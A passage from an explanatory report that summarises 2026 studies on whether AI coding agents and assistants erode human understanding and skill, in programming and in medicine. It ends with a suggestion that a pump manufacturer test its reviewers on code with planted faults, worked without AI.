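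In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when an agent wrote most of the code. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent group built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less.

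These experiments measured understanding of particular code, not lasting loss of skill. Studies of learning come a little closer to measuring that loss. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice software engineers worked with or without AI. Those who had AI were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and Dumbalska (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026) found that people did worse and gave up more often once they lost access to AI. The tasks included mathematics and reading, but not programming.

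The best-known sign of skill loss among experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. But the study followed only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed, and other measures of detection did not clearly decline. According to the same paper, causal evidence for software engineers does not yet exist.

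How people use AI may affect their skill more than whether they use it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. The data suggest that people who use AI in place of practice gain less skill than people who use it alongside practice, even when both produce the same work. The difference seems to show up in tests taken without AI.

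A manufacturer could apply this by having its reviewers write some components themselves and regularly giving them code with planted faults to examine without AI. For a pump, the planted faults should include a stale sensor reading or a wrong alarm delay as well as coding slips. The results would show whether reviewers' skills were declining.
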